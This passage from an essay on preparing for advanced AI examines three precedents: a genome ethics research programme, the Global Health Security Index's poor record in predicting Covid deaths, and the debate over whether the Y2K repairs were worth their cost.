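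The research's contribution to either result is harder to judge. ELSIhub says only that the research added "momentum" to the 2008 law, and the accounts of its influence come mostly from a field that the programme funds. Congress might have passed the law without it. Critics also complain that some researchers relied on speculation and exaggerated possible harms, which could lead to bad policy or turn people against promising science. A law against a rare danger may do little good, even if somebody foresaw it correctly.

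The programme also had trouble staying independent of the project that funded it. A working group set up in 1989 created task forces on insurance and privacy and helped develop policy proposals. Its chair, the law professor Lori Andrews, resigned in 1996, accusing the NIH genome centre of interfering in the group's budget and public positions. Francis Collins, who then ran the centre, denied stopping the group from expressing opinions but said its autonomy had to have some limits. An outside review recommended dividing up the group's work, its remaining members resigned, and by 1997 the group no longer existed, though the research grants continued.

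Andrews later recalled Watson saying at a meeting that he had wanted a group that would "talk and talk and never get anything done". This is one participant's account, but it fits a complaint others made about the programme. A congressional committee had already objected in 1992 that the programme mainly supported academic research, and recommended a separate advisory commission that could deal with policy.

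The programme gives more reason to hope that problems with AI can be identified than that they can be solved quickly. A fixed share of public spending on AI research could support lawyers, economists and ethicists even when their work is out of fashion, allowing them to identify questions years before a legislature took them up. But an 18-year wait for a law is tolerable only if the technology spreads slowly. If AI companies supplied the money, an independent council would have to control it, or the researchers could end up in the same position as Andrews. Dolan and colleagues also advise funders to make clear who is responsible for turning research into policy. Some academics could do this with training and support, but others would do better to leave the drafting to someone who knows how a parliament works.

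### A preparedness index and a pandemic

The Global Health Security Index tested a different idea, that one can measure a country's general capacity to respond to an emergency before it happens. It came out in autumn 2019, shortly before Covid-19 began to spread, and gave 195 countries scores out of 100 for how well they could prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The United States came first with 83.5, and Britain second with 77.9.

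The Global Health Security Index did badly in the first comparisons with what happened. *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses* (Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues, 2020) ranked 36 mostly rich countries on their cases, deaths, tests and recoveries up to 15 May 2020. New Zealand, which shared 35th place on the index, did best. The United States came 32nd and Britain 35th. But the figures were rough. They included an impossible recovery rate of 124 percent for New Zealand, and the epidemic had reached countries at different times.

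Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, examined Britain and the larger countries of the European Union and found that the relationship between preparedness scores and deaths reversed during the pandemic. Early on, countries with higher scores had more reported deaths per person (a correlation of 0.52). By the end of 2020 there was no correlation, and by July 2021 countries with higher scores had fewer deaths (a correlation of −0.55).

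Countries also differ in how well they count deaths. A country with good laboratories and death records finds more of its Covid deaths, so preparation can make its results look worse. Such a country is also likely to be richer and have more old people, whom the virus was much more likely to kill. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* corrects for missing deaths and age. Three hundred days after a country's first case, reported death rates were slightly higher in better-prepared countries, though the difference could have been chance. After the corrections, a preparedness score 10 percent higher went with a death rate about 10 percent lower.

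*Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19* (Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues, 2023) compared the index scores of 183 countries with their excess deaths, meaning deaths above the normal number. This measure depends less on whether doctors identified Covid as the cause. The correlation was 0.11 before adjusting for age, too weak to distinguish from zero, and −0.39 afterwards. The study used the index's 2021 edition, published during the pandemic, but the 2019 edition gave nearly identical results.

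Some parts of the index had a much stronger link with deaths than others.

| What the index measured | Correlation with age-adjusted excess deaths |
|---|---|
| Effectiveness of government | −0.60 |
| Capacity of clinics and hospitals | −0.41 |
| Emergency preparedness and response planning | −0.27 |
| Practising response plans | −0.12 |
| Emergency response operations | −0.03 |

The last two correlations are too weak to distinguish from zero. This does not show that rehearsing for a crisis is useless, because it is hard to tell from an index compiled from public information whether officials learned anything from a drill. The result does suggest that a plan helps less if the government carrying it out is ineffective.

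The overall finding also depends on which estimates of excess deaths are used. When Ledesma and colleagues repeated their analysis with estimates from the World Health Organization and *The Economist*, which rely more on reported Covid deaths than their original set, the link between the overall score and excess deaths disappeared. Only the part of the index that covers political, social and economic conditions was still linked to fewer deaths.

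Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* that the index may partly measure how developed a country is. Among 59 countries, those with higher scores had fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. But advanced economies scored 58 on average and emerging ones 47, and the link mostly disappeared within each group. Smaller groups make a real effect harder to detect, so this result weakens the case for the index without refuting it.

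Trust may have mattered more during the COVID-19 pandemic than anything on an official preparedness checklist. In *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022) found no meaningful link across 177 countries between preparedness scores and infection rates or the share of infected people who died, after adjusting for factors such as age and income. Countries where people trusted the government and one another had fewer infections. If trust itself was the cause, bringing every country up to at least Denmark's level of trust between people might have cut infections by 40 percent. That is a big assumption, because well-run countries may have both more trust and better policies.

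Someone will probably publish a ranking of countries' readiness for advanced AI, and governments should be wary of it. A country could score well by publishing a strategy, appointing an official and holding a drill, yet have nobody who can order a compromised system offline. Testing what institutions can do would be better. For instance, an independent research lab could ask a hospital to work for a day without its main computer system and measure how many patients it could still treat.

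Comparisons between countries soon after an AI incident could also mislead. A country that requires companies to report attacks will appear to suffer more of them than one that does not, just as countries with good laboratories appeared to have more Covid deaths. Reporters who know this can ask how each country counts incidents before declaring that preparation has failed.

### The year 2000 repairs

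Preparation can also appear to have worked when there was little to prevent. Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so they could treat 2000 as 1900. Engineers feared that banks, power stations and telephone networks would fail on 1 January 2000. Organisations around the world spent several years finding and repairing the faulty programs, and very little went wrong when the day came.

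Fox Business' *Y2K* cites an estimate by the market research firm IDC that the United States spent $134 billion preparing for the Y2K bug, and that organisations spent another $13 billion fixing minor problems over the next two years. Britain spent about £20 billion, according to Computer Weekly's *Was Y2K a costly non-event?*. The later American repairs cost about a tenth as much as the preparations, which could be because the preparations worked or because there was never much to repair.

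The US Senate's special committee on the Y2K problem took the view that preparation had prevented a crisis, and called its final report *Y2K Aftermath – Crisis Averted* (2000). The Australian economist John Quiggin argues in *The Y2K scare* (2005) that most of the worldwide spending was unproductive or at least misdirected. His main evidence, set out in *Mini Y2K on the way* (2005), is that countries that did almost nothing to prepare were unaffected. If the danger had been great, those countries should have suffered.

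Defenders of the Y2K repairs offer several explanations for why countries that spent less also had few problems. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) argues that developing countries relied less on computers and were more used to coping when things went wrong. Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug* reports that, according to the Senate committee's chairman, many people abroad were too embarrassed to talk about their failures. Countries that waited could also use software that manufacturers had already repaired for American and British customers, so they may have avoided problems partly because of other people's spending. These explanations fit poor countries better than they fit Italy, a rich country that critics often cite as having spent far less.

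The evidence best supports a mixed verdict on the Y2K repairs. Before 2000, the US Department of Commerce found that energy, finance, telecommunications and transport, on which the rest of the economy depends, were among the best-prepared sectors. It expected failures in small businesses to have limited effects and be fairly easy to fix. A later American report, which claimed success for the repairs according to Quiggin's *Y2K*, still concluded that small businesses had been right to "fix on failure", or wait until something broke. Computerworld cites an IDC estimate that organisations worldwide had overspent by some $70 billion. It also notes that the work led many companies to replace outdated systems, so even some unnecessary repairs had benefits.

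The same distinction would be useful in preparing for AI. A power company should repair a dangerous flaw before anyone exploits it, while a small shop might reasonably wait and restore its records from a backup. But fixing things after they fail works only if failures are visible, limited and spread out. An AI-assisted attack could hit thousands of shops at once through the same software, leaving too few engineers to help them all.

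Preparing for the year 2000 was also easier because the date was known precisely. The Canberra Times' *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour* quotes the Australian Treasury's observation that this was not true of most economic disturbances. The known date gave every company the same deadline and let governments stop paying for preparations once it had passed. Advanced AI has no such date, so people could keep paying for unnecessary preparations for years, or abandon useful ones just before they were needed.

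Quiggin points out that almost no serious peer-reviewed research examined how bad the year 2000 problem was or which response was best, and 25 years later hardly anyone has changed their mind. Engineers could have settled part of the argument cheaply by keeping copies of unrepaired programs and running them on isolated machines with the clocks set to January 2000. People preparing for AI can still collect this kind of evidence. Before a hospital repairs a flaw that an AI model has found, a tester can attack a copy of the system and record which services fail. A government planning to help small clinics with security could start in some regions a year before others and compare how many attacks succeed in each.
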